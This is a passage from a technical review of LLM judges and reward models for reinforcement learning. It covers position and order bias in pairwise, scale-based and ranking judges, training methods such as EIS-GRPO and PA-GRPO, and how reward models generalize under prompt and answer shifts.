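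| EIS-GRPO | 81.1% | 56.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

EIS-GRPO produced the highest consistency and the most pairs judged correctly in both orders, and it took half as long as the GRPO run that used both orders as separate examples. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the researchers built for the study, it raised consistency from 68.6% to 80.5% and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 37.7% to 45.0%.

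The method needs large groups, though. With 24 verdicts per pair instead of 32, EIS-GRPO was right in both orders on 40.7% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, slightly below the 41.3% for balanced GRPO with 32. Training on reasoning also lowered the judge's score on a test of helpfulness and safety from 83.3 to 77.8. Greater capability can help more than this training. Without it, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was right in both orders on 73.1% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs and gave the same verdict in both orders on 87.5%.

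### A reward for agreement

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reward agreement directly. Their method, PA-GRPO, samples the same number of verdicts in each order and matches each verdict with one from the other order. The reward, apart from small terms for length and format, is

R = s + c × g,

where s is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and g is +1 if the matched verdicts pick the same answer and −1 if they don't. The default weight is c = 1. PA-GRPO then calculates each advantage from the mean and standard deviation over both orders, with no within-order term.

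The researchers trained three models on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The table compares PA-GRPO with ordinary GRPO, in percent.

| Model and training | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench right in both | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | JudgeBench right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 | 48.2 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PA-GRPO | 77.6 | 88.0 | 71.7 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
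| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 78.1 | 82.5 | 69.3 | 50.4 | 62.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, PA-GRPO | 78.8 | 86.4 | 72.0 | 60.1 | 70.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, GRPO | 81.0 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, PA-GRPO | 81.4 | 91.6 | 74.8 | 59.4 | 75.2 | 43.4 |

PA-GRPO helped the two smaller models most. Some of the reported accuracies are too high to be consistent with the other columns, which suggests that the researchers calculated them differently. For Llama with PA-GRPO on JudgeBench, for example, the other columns imply an average accuracy of at most 53.3%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is probably a more reliable measure.

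Without reasoning, the untrained Llama model had a consistency of only 25.2% on MT-Bench. When the same model reasoned first, its consistency rose to 68.2%, well above the 42.1% to 59.4% that the researchers report for three methods that correct the bias at inference. The fair comparison for PA-GRPO is from 68.2% to 88.0%, because the model reasoned first in both cases.

For Llama on MT-Bench, adding only the agreement reward to GRPO raised consistency from 80.6% to 83.1% but lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 75.2%. Adding only the pooled advantage raised consistency to 84.2% and accuracy to 76.6%. This conflicts with the result from Xu, Zhou and colleagues, whose judge barely improved with a pooled advantage alone. The two studies used different models, training pairs and rewards, and neither shows which of these differences explains the conflict.

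The consistency gained from training also depends on whether swapping the answers swaps their letters. In training it does, because the first answer is always labelled A. When the researchers changed the order but let each answer keep its letter, the Llama judge's consistency fell from 87.2% to 66.9% on PreferenceBench and from 58.3% to 45.5% on JudgeBench. A developer should therefore use the same labelling scheme in training and in use, or vary it during training.

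### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to all this training is that a judge can pass a swap test by making the same mistake in both orders. The table compares how strongly each method discourages this, using the two answers about slow-rising bread, where the rater preferred the one that suggested a warmer shelf. It shows the reward for each of a judge's two verdicts, one per order, leaving out format and length. For the squared-error method, it shows the loss if the judge gives the better answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.2.

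| Method | Right in both | Right in one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIS-GRPO | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| R3-SQL's version of J1's idea | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| PA-GRPO | 2, 2 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Squared-error method (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.59 | 1.61 |

PA-GRPO is the only one of the four that scores a consistently wrong judge above one that is right half the time, with an average reward of 0 against −1. This doesn't mean that training will favour wrong verdicts, because GRPO reinforces each verdict according to its own reward. Suppose the judge is right with probability p in the other order. A right verdict then earns 1 + c(2p − 1) on average, and a wrong one earns the negative of that. The advantage of being right is

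2 + 2c(2p − 1).

With c at 1, this equals 4p, so the incentive to be right is never negative but shrinks as the judge gets worse in the other order. With c at 2, it equals 8p − 2, which is negative when p is below one quarter. Training would then push a judge that is usually wrong in one order towards being wrong in the other as well. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues raised c from 1 to 2 for the Llama judge, its MT-Bench consistency rose from 88.0% to 88.6%, its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, and the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 16.3% to 18.1%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction the formula predicts for hard pairs.

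The Qwen3-32B results on JudgeBench show the same problem at the default weight. PA-GRPO made the judge slightly more consistent than ordinary GRPO did, but the judge was right in both orders on fewer pairs. For multiple-choice questions, PA-GRPO gives the agreement reward to whichever answer is most common across five orders, even if that answer is wrong. Accuracy still rose substantially on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Qwen3-8B's most common answer was right 56.7% of the time after PA-GRPO, compared with 43.8% after ordinary GRPO.

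Even without a reward for agreement, training can make a judge give the wrong verdict in both orders more often. On JudgeBench, EIS-GRPO increased consistent pairs from 241 to 284, with 27 more right in both orders and 16 more wrong in both. Counting each order separately, the judge gave only 11 more right verdicts out of 700, a difference that could easily be chance. Training with GRPO on both orders as separate examples made the judge more consistent but lowered its average accuracy from 64.7% to 62.9%.

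This is a real drawback for a developer who queries both orders and counts a contradiction as a tie. A tie keeps the pair from rewarding the worse answer, but if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders, the policy learns from it. The developer gains 27 correct training signals and 16 incorrect ones. That may still be worthwhile, but the rise in consistency from 69% to 81% makes the improvement look much larger than these counts do.

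*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) proposes training order-sensitive language models in general for both accuracy and stability. Its method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization, calculates an accuracy advantage by comparing answers within a group and a stability advantage by comparing groups, then combines the two to update the model. The method therefore rewards accuracy directly instead of using stability as a proxy for it. But if every answer in a group is wrong, none gains an accuracy advantage. The combined advantage would then not discourage the model from giving the same wrong answer in every order, unless the stability advantage also depends on correctness.

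## Order effects when judges rank groups or read scoring scales

A swap test needs two answers, so a developer cannot run one on a judge that scores a single answer, but order can still affect the score. Many such judges read a scale with a description for each level, for example from 1 for an answer that ignores the question to 5 for one that answers it fully. The judge picks one description from this list and may favour certain positions in it. Judges that rank a group of answers have the same problem as pairwise judges, but with many more possible orders.

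### The order of a scoring scale

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges on chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, short stories from the HANNA collection, and summaries from SummEval. In the main experiment, the judge read one answer and a five-level scale, wrote feedback and gave a score.

If the scale were always listed in the same order, counting how often a judge picks each place in the list would not reveal a bias. For example, if most answers deserve a 4 and the 4 is always listed fourth, an unbiased judge will usually pick the fourth place. The researchers therefore showed each item with ten orders of the scale. Five count up from different starting points (1 2 3 4 5, then 2 3 4 5 1, and so on) and five count down (5 4 3 2 1, then 4 3 2 1 5, and so on), so every score appears twice in every place. A judge that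 gives an answer a 4 regardless of order will pick each place in two of the ten runs, or 20% of the time. Any consistent departure from 20% must come from the order.

The table shows the percentage of times each judge picked the first and last places. The final column summarises the bias across all five places and all four datasets. It is the standard deviation of the places' effects on the log-odds of a choice, estimated by a statistical model that accounts for the answer and the judge's general leniency.

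| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last | Spread of position effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 16.8 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 | 24.3 | 18.4 | 22.9 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 24.3 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9 | 29.3 | 11.5 | 31.4 | 0.72 |

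GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last. All the judges read the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the judge, not the layout. On an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, Gemma-3-27B's bias should push scores up and GPT-OSS-20B's should push them down. GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased. A position one standard deviation above average raises the odds of being chosen by a factor of about 1.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.1 for Gemma-3-27B.

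Changes to the prompt did little to reduce the bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order barely changed the average spread (0.373, against 0.377 without the instruction), and writing the scale as prose instead of a list raised it to 0.455. The best of the five changes, giving the judge a worked reference point at each end of the scale, lowered the spread to 0.249. Changing the sampling temperature had no clear effect on the bias. Two-level and nine-level scales were usually worse than three-level or five-level ones, so replacing a five-level scale with a pass-or-fail one may strengthen the bias.

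### The order of the criteria

Developers often reduce the number of calls to a judge by asking for several scores at once, such as a story's coherence, empathy and surprise. The judge then scores each criterion from 1 to 5 without a list of score descriptions, but the criteria still appear in an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues rotated the criteria in the same balanced way, using 12 orders for HANNA's six criteria and eight for SummEval's four.

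In 58 of 60 tests, each covering one judge and one criterion, the score depended significantly on where the criterion stood in the list. The average score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it when the criterion came fourth. GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference among score descriptions, still had average gaps of 0.25 points on HANNA and 0.30 on SummEval. A judge that shows little of one kind of order effect can therefore still show the other.

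One possible cause is that the judge writes its scores one after another, so each score can depend on those before it. A low coherence score might lower the engagement score that follows. The study did not test this explanation. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would remove the effect, but a six-criterion rubric would then need six calls per answer.

These gaps are averages over many texts, and a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally does no harm in GRPO. Such a shift could matter if the developer compares scores to a fixed threshold, for example by accepting only answers that score at least 4 for relevance.

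### Why the least biased judge still changed its winner

The study also tested whether the order of the scale changes which answer wins. On three datasets with four competing answers per prompt, the researchers picked the top answer using the average score over the ten balanced orders, then again using ten readings of the ordinary 1-to-5 order. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two methods picked different winners on 21% of prompts on MT-Bench, 36% on Vicuna-Bench and 38% on SummEval. The winner changed less often for Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge (18%, 25% and 33%).

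A judge's average bias and its number of reversals depend on different things, so one can be large while the other is small. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.0 and the runner-up 3.6. If a new order adds 0.5 to both, the judge is clearly biased but still picks the same winner. Now suppose the new order raises or lowers each answer's score by 0.5, with either direction equally likely. The average shift is zero, but a quarter of the time the leader drops to 3.5 while the runner-up rises to 4.1. Reversals depend on how much the effect of order varies between answers, and averaging hides that variation. A judge that picked one of five places at random for every item would choose each place 20% of the time and appear perfectly unbiased, just as a pairwise judge can have perfect preference fairness and poor position consistency.

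Some of the reversals may come from ties. At a temperature of zero, a judge that reads the same order ten times gives nearly the same whole number each time. If three of four answers tie for the top score of 4, an arbitrary rule has to pick the winner. Averaging over ten different orders breaks the tie with fractional scores, such as 4.1, 3.9 and 4.3, so the winner can change even though no score has moved by half a point. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues do not report how many reversals began as ties, so the figures of 21% to 38% probably overstate how often order overturns a real lead. The figures also aren't evidence that the ten-order winner is the better answer.

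Averaging a judge's scores over ten orders, rather than over ten readings of one order, significantly improved their correlation with human scores in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by at most 0.083. Three orders gave 70% of the gain from ten and five gave 87%, while ten readings of a single order gave only 8%. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The researchers did not train a policy, so the effect on training is unknown. Developers who use best-of-n sampling have the most direct reason to average, because that method keeps only the top-scoring answer.

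### Exposure and agreement in ranked lists

For a judge that ranks several answers in one call, two measures separate average bias from inconsistency. Exposure by position is the chance that the answer shown in a given slot comes first in the ranking. If the order is random and the judge ignores it, each of N slots has an exposure of 1/N. Rank agreement is how closely the rankings match when the judge sees the same answers in different orders. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, averaged over pairs of rankings:

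τ = (pairs of answers ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

Five answers form ten pairs. If one ranking is a, b, c, d, e and another is b, a, c, d, e, they agree on the order of nine pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used GPT-5.2 to rank answers from five versions of a Llama model, four of which they had trained on preferences from different selections of human raters. The judge ranked the five answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, in a new random order each time. Across these 15,000 rankings, exposure by slot ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, compared with an even 20%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that range across so many rankings, but the effect is small. The study used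 the rankings to evaluate finished models, not as a reward.

Across the same calls, Kendall's τ averaged 0.776, which means that two calls ranked about one pair in nine in opposite orders. Agreement on the top answer, corrected for chance, was 0.710 (Fleiss' κ). If the five models came first about equally often, two calls picked different winners about 23% of the time, despite the nearly even exposure. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary randomness, though the judge ran at a temperature of zero.

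Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found a much wider gap between the two measures in a different task. Their models reordered lists of films or books by what a user with a known history would probably choose next, rather than judging the quality of answers. The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the lists had 25 items, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a strong judge that ranks five answers.

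The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films, each in 20 orders. The hit rate is the share of lists where the top five included a film the user later chose. Exposure is the chance of reaching the top five.

| Method | Model calls per list | Hit rate | Exposure across slots | Rank agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 55.6% | later slots favoured | 0.64 |
| Combining three shuffled rankings | 3 | 54.8% | less skewed | 0.75 |
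| Correcting for measured slot bias | up to 10, plus calibration | 59.2% | flatter | 0.12 |
| Picking the best, removing it and reshuffling | 25 | 56.3% | flatter | 0.83 |

The researchers adapted their correction for slot bias from an earlier method called STELLA. It had the highest hit rate and flattened the exposure, but its rankings barely agreed with one another, probably because it learns only from the item that comes first in each of at most ten shuffles. Most of the 25 films never come first, so it has little evidence for ordering them. A developer who checked only exposure would think the method had solved the problem. If its output were used as a ranking reward, most answers would get rewards that depended heavily on the shuffle.

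### Ranking rewards and repeated calls

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used a group ranking as part of the reward for a model that answers questions about images. An exact check of the final answer gives 1 or 0. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, then reads all the correct answers to a prompt in one call and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. With K correct answers, each one scores

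(answers ranked below it + ½ × answers tied with it) / (K − 1),

and the reward adds this score, minus the average score of the correct answers, to the result of the exact check. Suppose the judge puts answer a first, b and c in a tie, and d last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers get 0, so no mistake in the ranking can put a wrong answer above a correct one. But when every answer in the group is correct, the ranking alone decides which ones GRPO reinforces.

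The method increased the share of reliable answers, which the researchers defined as correct answers that followed from the reasoning. Training with the exact check alone gave 47.4% reliable answers, adding a separate score for each answer gave 52.3%, and adding the group ranking gave 54.7%.

To compare how much the rewards varied, they also ran the judge four times on the same responses at a temperature of 0.7, using 500 prompts with eight responses each. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with group ranking. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because wrong answers always get a ranking reward of 0 and would lower the average variance if they were included. If about 38% of the responses were wrong, this could account for the whole difference.

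Even a real drop in variance would show only that the judge gives similar rewards when it is run repeatedly. Suppose a judge ranks four equally good answers purely by position, with the first ranked best. If the order never changes, every call gives the same ranking rewards of 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, and the variance is zero. If the order is shuffled before each call, every answer gets each of these rewards equally often and the variance is 0.139, almost nine times the reported 0.016. The description of the experiment mentions no reordering, so its result cannot rule out such a bias. This judge, GPT-OSS-20B, may have one, because it favoured the first option on a scoring scale, although a preference among score descriptions need not extend to answers. Running the judge several times in one order and several times in shuffled orders would show whether it does, since any extra variance in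 the shuffled runs would come from the order.

### Tournaments of pairwise comparisons

A developer can also rank a group by having a judge compare its answers in pairs, and use each answer's share of wins as the reward. Comparing every pair in a group of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight. Judging each pair in both orders doubles this to 56, as *MatrixReward* (2026) notes. The paper describes a judge that compares two answers on each item of a rubric, and whose prompt includes a warning not to infer quality from position. However, a similar warning had almost no effect on the judges that read scoring scales.

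Two recent systems reduce the number of comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents and compares only attempts with the same test result. The judge compares passing attempts on how cleanly they worked and failing attempts on how much progress they made. It compares every pair in groups of fewer than five attempts. For larger groups, the system uses a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs attempts with similar records in earlier rounds. Each comparison presents the two attempts in random order to reduce position bias.

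*Reasoning Arena* (2026) starts comparing answers as soon as they finish, and chooses opponents so that the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of answers instead of quadratically. Some answers then face harder opponents than others, so raw win rates would be unfair. The system therefore fits a Bradley–Terry strength to each answer, which accounts for the strength of its opponents.

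Position bias can badly distort a tournament if the schedule doesn't control which answer is listed first. Suppose eight equally good answers play a full round robin, the judge gives the first slot a 73% chance of winning, and the program always lists the lower-numbered answer first. Answer 1 is then first in all seven of its comparisons and should win 73% of them, while answer 8 is never first and should win 27%. Assigning slots at random removes this advantage only on average, whereas a balanced schedule, in which every answer is first three or four times, keeps every answer's expected share of wins between 47% and 53%. Slot assignment matters more in a Swiss-style tournament than in a round robin, because a Swiss-style tournament tends to match answers of similar quality, and verdicts on those pairs flip most easily.

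A Bradley–Terry model could also include a term for the effect of being listed first, as *BayesJudge* does for pairs of summaries. This term would be estimated from comparisons across many prompts and would correct only the average bias.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves that a simple form of position bias makes updates noisier but leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the order of the answers does not depend on what the policy wrote. Tournaments that run while the policy is still writing could easily violate that condition. Short answers tend to finish early, so a program that lists answers in the order they finish will usually put the shorter one first. If the judge favoured the first slot, the policy would then learn to write shorter answers, even if the judge had no preference about length.

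## Fixed reward models on unfamiliar prompts and answers

A reward model with no position bias may still have to score text unlike anything in its training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They changed the prompts and the answers separately and measured how each change affected the reward model's accuracy and calibration.

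### Translated prompts and translated answers

LeVine and colleagues used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, the oldest of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues later tested for position bias. Its training data included English texts, each with two summaries and a human judgement of which was better. The text serves as the prompt and the summaries as the answers. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original judgements as labels. The results in the table are averages over the three languages.

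| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 percentage points, which is about 9% of its advantage over guessing (50% accuracy). Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, or about 30% of that advantage. Some of this larger drop may come from translation errors, since a bad translation can turn the better summary into the worse one and make the original label wrong.

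LeVine and colleagues did not establish why answers matter more than prompts. One likely reason is that both answers in a pair share a prompt, so any error the prompt adds equally to their scores cancels when the scores are compared, but unfamiliar answers can each produce a different error.

A second, less reassuring possible reason is that the reward model largely ignores the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts had become completely random, so the model must have chosen many of its preferred summaries from the summaries alone, perhaps by their fluency or length. Ignoring the prompt would help the model cope with prompt shift, but it would also leave it unable to tell whether a summary is faithful to the text.

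### Confidence under mild and severe shifts

If a reward model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Assuming this holds for the DeBERTa model, its average confidence was about 87% on the English text, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated answers. Translating the prompts therefore lowered its confidence more than its accuracy, which is why its calibration improved. Translating the answers lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points but its confidence by only about 1 point.

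Scrambling different shares of the words varied the size of the shift. Scrambling a small share of the words in the answers reduced accuracy faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. Scrambling most of the words lowered confidence as well, and the calibration error dropped below its level on the original text. The translated text gave results similar to scrambling about 15% of the words.

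Good calibration on badly scrambled answers has little value because accuracy on them is poor. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the original labels may no longer apply to these answers. Mild shifts are a more serious problem for training because the answers still look normal and the model's confidence does not reflect its lower accuracy.

### A detector for unfamiliar inputs

LeVine and colleagues also adapted a detector from work on classifiers, called the energy score. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, it is

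E = −log(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

A higher E marks the pair as less familiar. The idea is that a classifier's raw score for a category rises as an input looks more like that category's training examples, so low scores for every category suggest an input unlike any of them. If a reward model gives two summaries scores of 2 and 1, E is −2.3. If it gives them −1 and −2, E is 0.7. The model's confidence is 73% for both pairs because the scores differ by 1 in each, so confidence alone would not distinguish them.

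The detector did better than guessing, but not well. Its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.63 for translated prompts, 0.73 for translated answers and 0.77 when both were translated. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 60% to 72% of the other. On scrambled text, it did better than a detector based on confidence.

The energy-score detector treats a high reward as a sign of familiarity, which is its main weakness as a safeguard. It can flag a familiar pair of answers as unfamiliar because they are bad, and it can miss an unfamiliar answer that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour overrated answers, so the detector is most likely to miss the errors that do the most harm. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary.

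These effect sizes are out of date. In tests by Fein and colleagues, this DeBERTa model did little better than guessing on RewardBench 2, far behind newer reward models. Later work on newer models confirms that accuracy falls on unfamiliar data, but the finding that prompts matter less than answers needs some qualification.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, trains the policy to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward, which anyone can calculate from how much the training changed an answer's probability:

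r(y) = λ log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

This is the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, solved for the reward. It omits the term λ log Z, which is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which are separately trained scalar reward models. They trained both kinds on three preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

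Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, explicit and implicit rewards were almost equally accurate on familiar data (76.6% and 76.7%). On the other datasets, explicit rewards averaged 66.3% and implicit rewards 63.5%. The explicit reward was more accurate in about half of the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. A developer who compared them only on familiar held-out pairs would have seen no reason to prefer either.

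Both kinds lost at least 10 points, so the choice between them matters less than the shift. But these averages also reflect differences in how hard the datasets are. Comparing rewards on the same test set separates the effect of the shift from these differences. The next table shows accuracy in percent for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, on the three datasets also used for training.

| Training data | Reward | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Arena |
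|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | explicit | 70.4 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| HH-RLHF | implicit | 70.8 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | explicit | 58.0 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | implicit | 56.8 | 74.2 | 71.1 |
| Arena | explicit | 54.2 | 66.2 | 74.1 |
| Arena | implicit | 52.4 | 67.0 | 72.9 |

On HH-RLHF, explicit rewards trained on other data were 12 to 16 points less accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF. On Arena, the explicit reward trained on UltraFeedback was as accurate as the one trained on Arena, perhaps partly because UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger. People chose the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Arena, while GPT-4 chose them in UltraFeedback. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from concept shift, meaning a different standard for a good answer, rather than from a failure to recognise good answers.

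Lin and colleagues also tested each kind of shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, using preferences from the same group of labellers for both. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one under both shifts.

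One explanation, which Lin and colleagues cite as a conjecture, is that learning to write good answers is harder than learning to recognise them. The formula for the implicit reward also suggests that unusual wording can change the score even if it has no effect on quality, because the reward adds up a log-probability ratio for every token. An explicit reward model instead processes the whole answer before scoring it.

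The pattern has exceptions. On *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, when Gemma-2B was trained on Arena, the implicit reward scored 60.1% and the explicit reward scored 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward led by 6 to 7 points.

The difference in accuracy also affected a trained policy. In an iterative form of DPO, Gemma-2B generated eight answers to each new prompt, then trained on pairs made of the answers a reward scored highest and lowest. Before this stage, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a chat test, was 10.1%. Two rounds of training raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The experiment used one small policy, but both versions started from the same point and differed only in the reward.

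### When several rules fit the training data

Held-out accuracy doesn't show which rule a reward model has learned. Suppose every preferred answer in the training data follows the user's instruction and also sounds like a typical helpful reply. A reward model that scores answers on whether they follow the instruction and one that scores them only on tone will both fit the data perfectly. Their rankings will differ only on new prompts where the correct answer sounds odd.

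In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built tests to separate such rules. They assembled 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. Most of their results use LLaMA-30B, an open language model from 2023. Many of the shifts are large. A reward model trained on Python programming problems was 84% accurate on US history questions, and one trained on easy visual puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones. Results like these suggest the models had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

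The other shifts test for specific mistakes. In a simplified example, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without writing in capitals, even though using capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the answer in capitals higher. They also tended to give higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction was to give an inaccurate one, and to answers that repeated common misconceptions.

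Clymer and colleagues compared these verdicts with a simple rule that always picks the answer with lower perplexity under the original language model, meaning the more predictable one. Across the test sets, the LLaMA-30B reward models' choices matched the correct label on 66% of pairs and the rule's choice on 70%. The rule works fairly well on ordinary data because there are more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so correct answers are usually easier to predict.

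This doesn't prove that the reward models learned to measure predictability. If they had, then the better the simple rule fitted a model's training data, the more of the rule's mistakes the model should have shared on new data. That correlation was weak, at 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead, on evidence they consider weak, that reward models most easily pick up features that are common in internet text, such as an agreeable persona, and that these features happen to correlate with predictability.

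Larger models did better on the large shifts but not on the ones designed to expose mistakes. Their errors also overlapped more with the simple rule's errors. The comparison covers only 2023 models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so it can't show how newer or much larger reward models would behave.

Changing the training method helped somewhat. On 15 especially difficult shifts, the study compared ordinary fine-tuning with mass mean shift, which scores answers along the difference between the average hidden states of good and bad examples. Fein and colleagues used the same kind of direction to remove position bias. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (94% versus 86%), but mass mean shift did better on the shifted data. As a share of the accuracy achievable by training on the target data, mass mean shift gained 12% over the simple rule and fine-tuning gained 4%, out of a possible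 48%. Mass mean shift was still close to random guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 shifts.

### Answers from different model families

A reward model may also meet answers from language models that were rare or absent in its training data. Fein and colleagues tested whether its scores depend on how closely an answer resembles the writing of a particular model. For each answer, they first calculated how predictable it was to a language model m:

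s(m) = log-probability of the answer under m / length of the answer in bytes.

Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. But s(m) alone mostly shows whether the text is ordinary, since a plain sentence is predictable to every model. They therefore subtracted the median value from a panel of nine other models:

relative likelihood = s(m) − median of s over the other nine models.

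Suppose a 500-byte answer has a log-probability of −300 under one of the Qwen models, so s is −0.60. If the median s for the other nine models is −0.66, the relative likelihood is 0.06, so the answer is somewhat more typical of that Qwen model than of the others.

The ten models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers used 2,400 prompts from real conversations, each with two answers drawn from a pool of 24 models. They calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, between an answer's reward and its relative likelihood under each of the ten models. The average size of the correlations, ignoring their signs, ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 across the five reward models. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with this many answers, so the relationship is real but weak. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate that they account for about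 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average. Each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some individual language models, which correspond to roughly 4% to 16% of the variation.

The correlation Fein and colleagues report can't establish their conclusion that reward models reward or punish particular styles. If one language model is better than the rest of the panel at predicting good answers, a reward that responded only to quality would still correlate with that model's relative likelihood. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, although Bradley–Terry training makes score differences meaningful only between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model happened to score all answers about programming highly, and one language model was unusually good at predicting code, the scores would correlate with that model's relative likelihood even if style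 never changed which answer won. A stronger test would rewrite the same content in several models' styles, check that the quality stayed the same, and compare the scores.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in a separate experiment. They had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen score the same answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, then ranked the scores within each prompt. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern held among reward models with the same training data. Because every reward model scored the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain the pattern.

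The cause may be shared factual errors rather than style, because a reward model probably has some of the same errors as the language model it is built on. It would then fail to penalize a false statement that other reward models would penalize. In either case, a reward model's base affects which answers it scores wrongly.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Many older benchmarks reuse prompts from tests that developers also run on finished language models, which can make a reward model seem to predict results on those tests better than it does.

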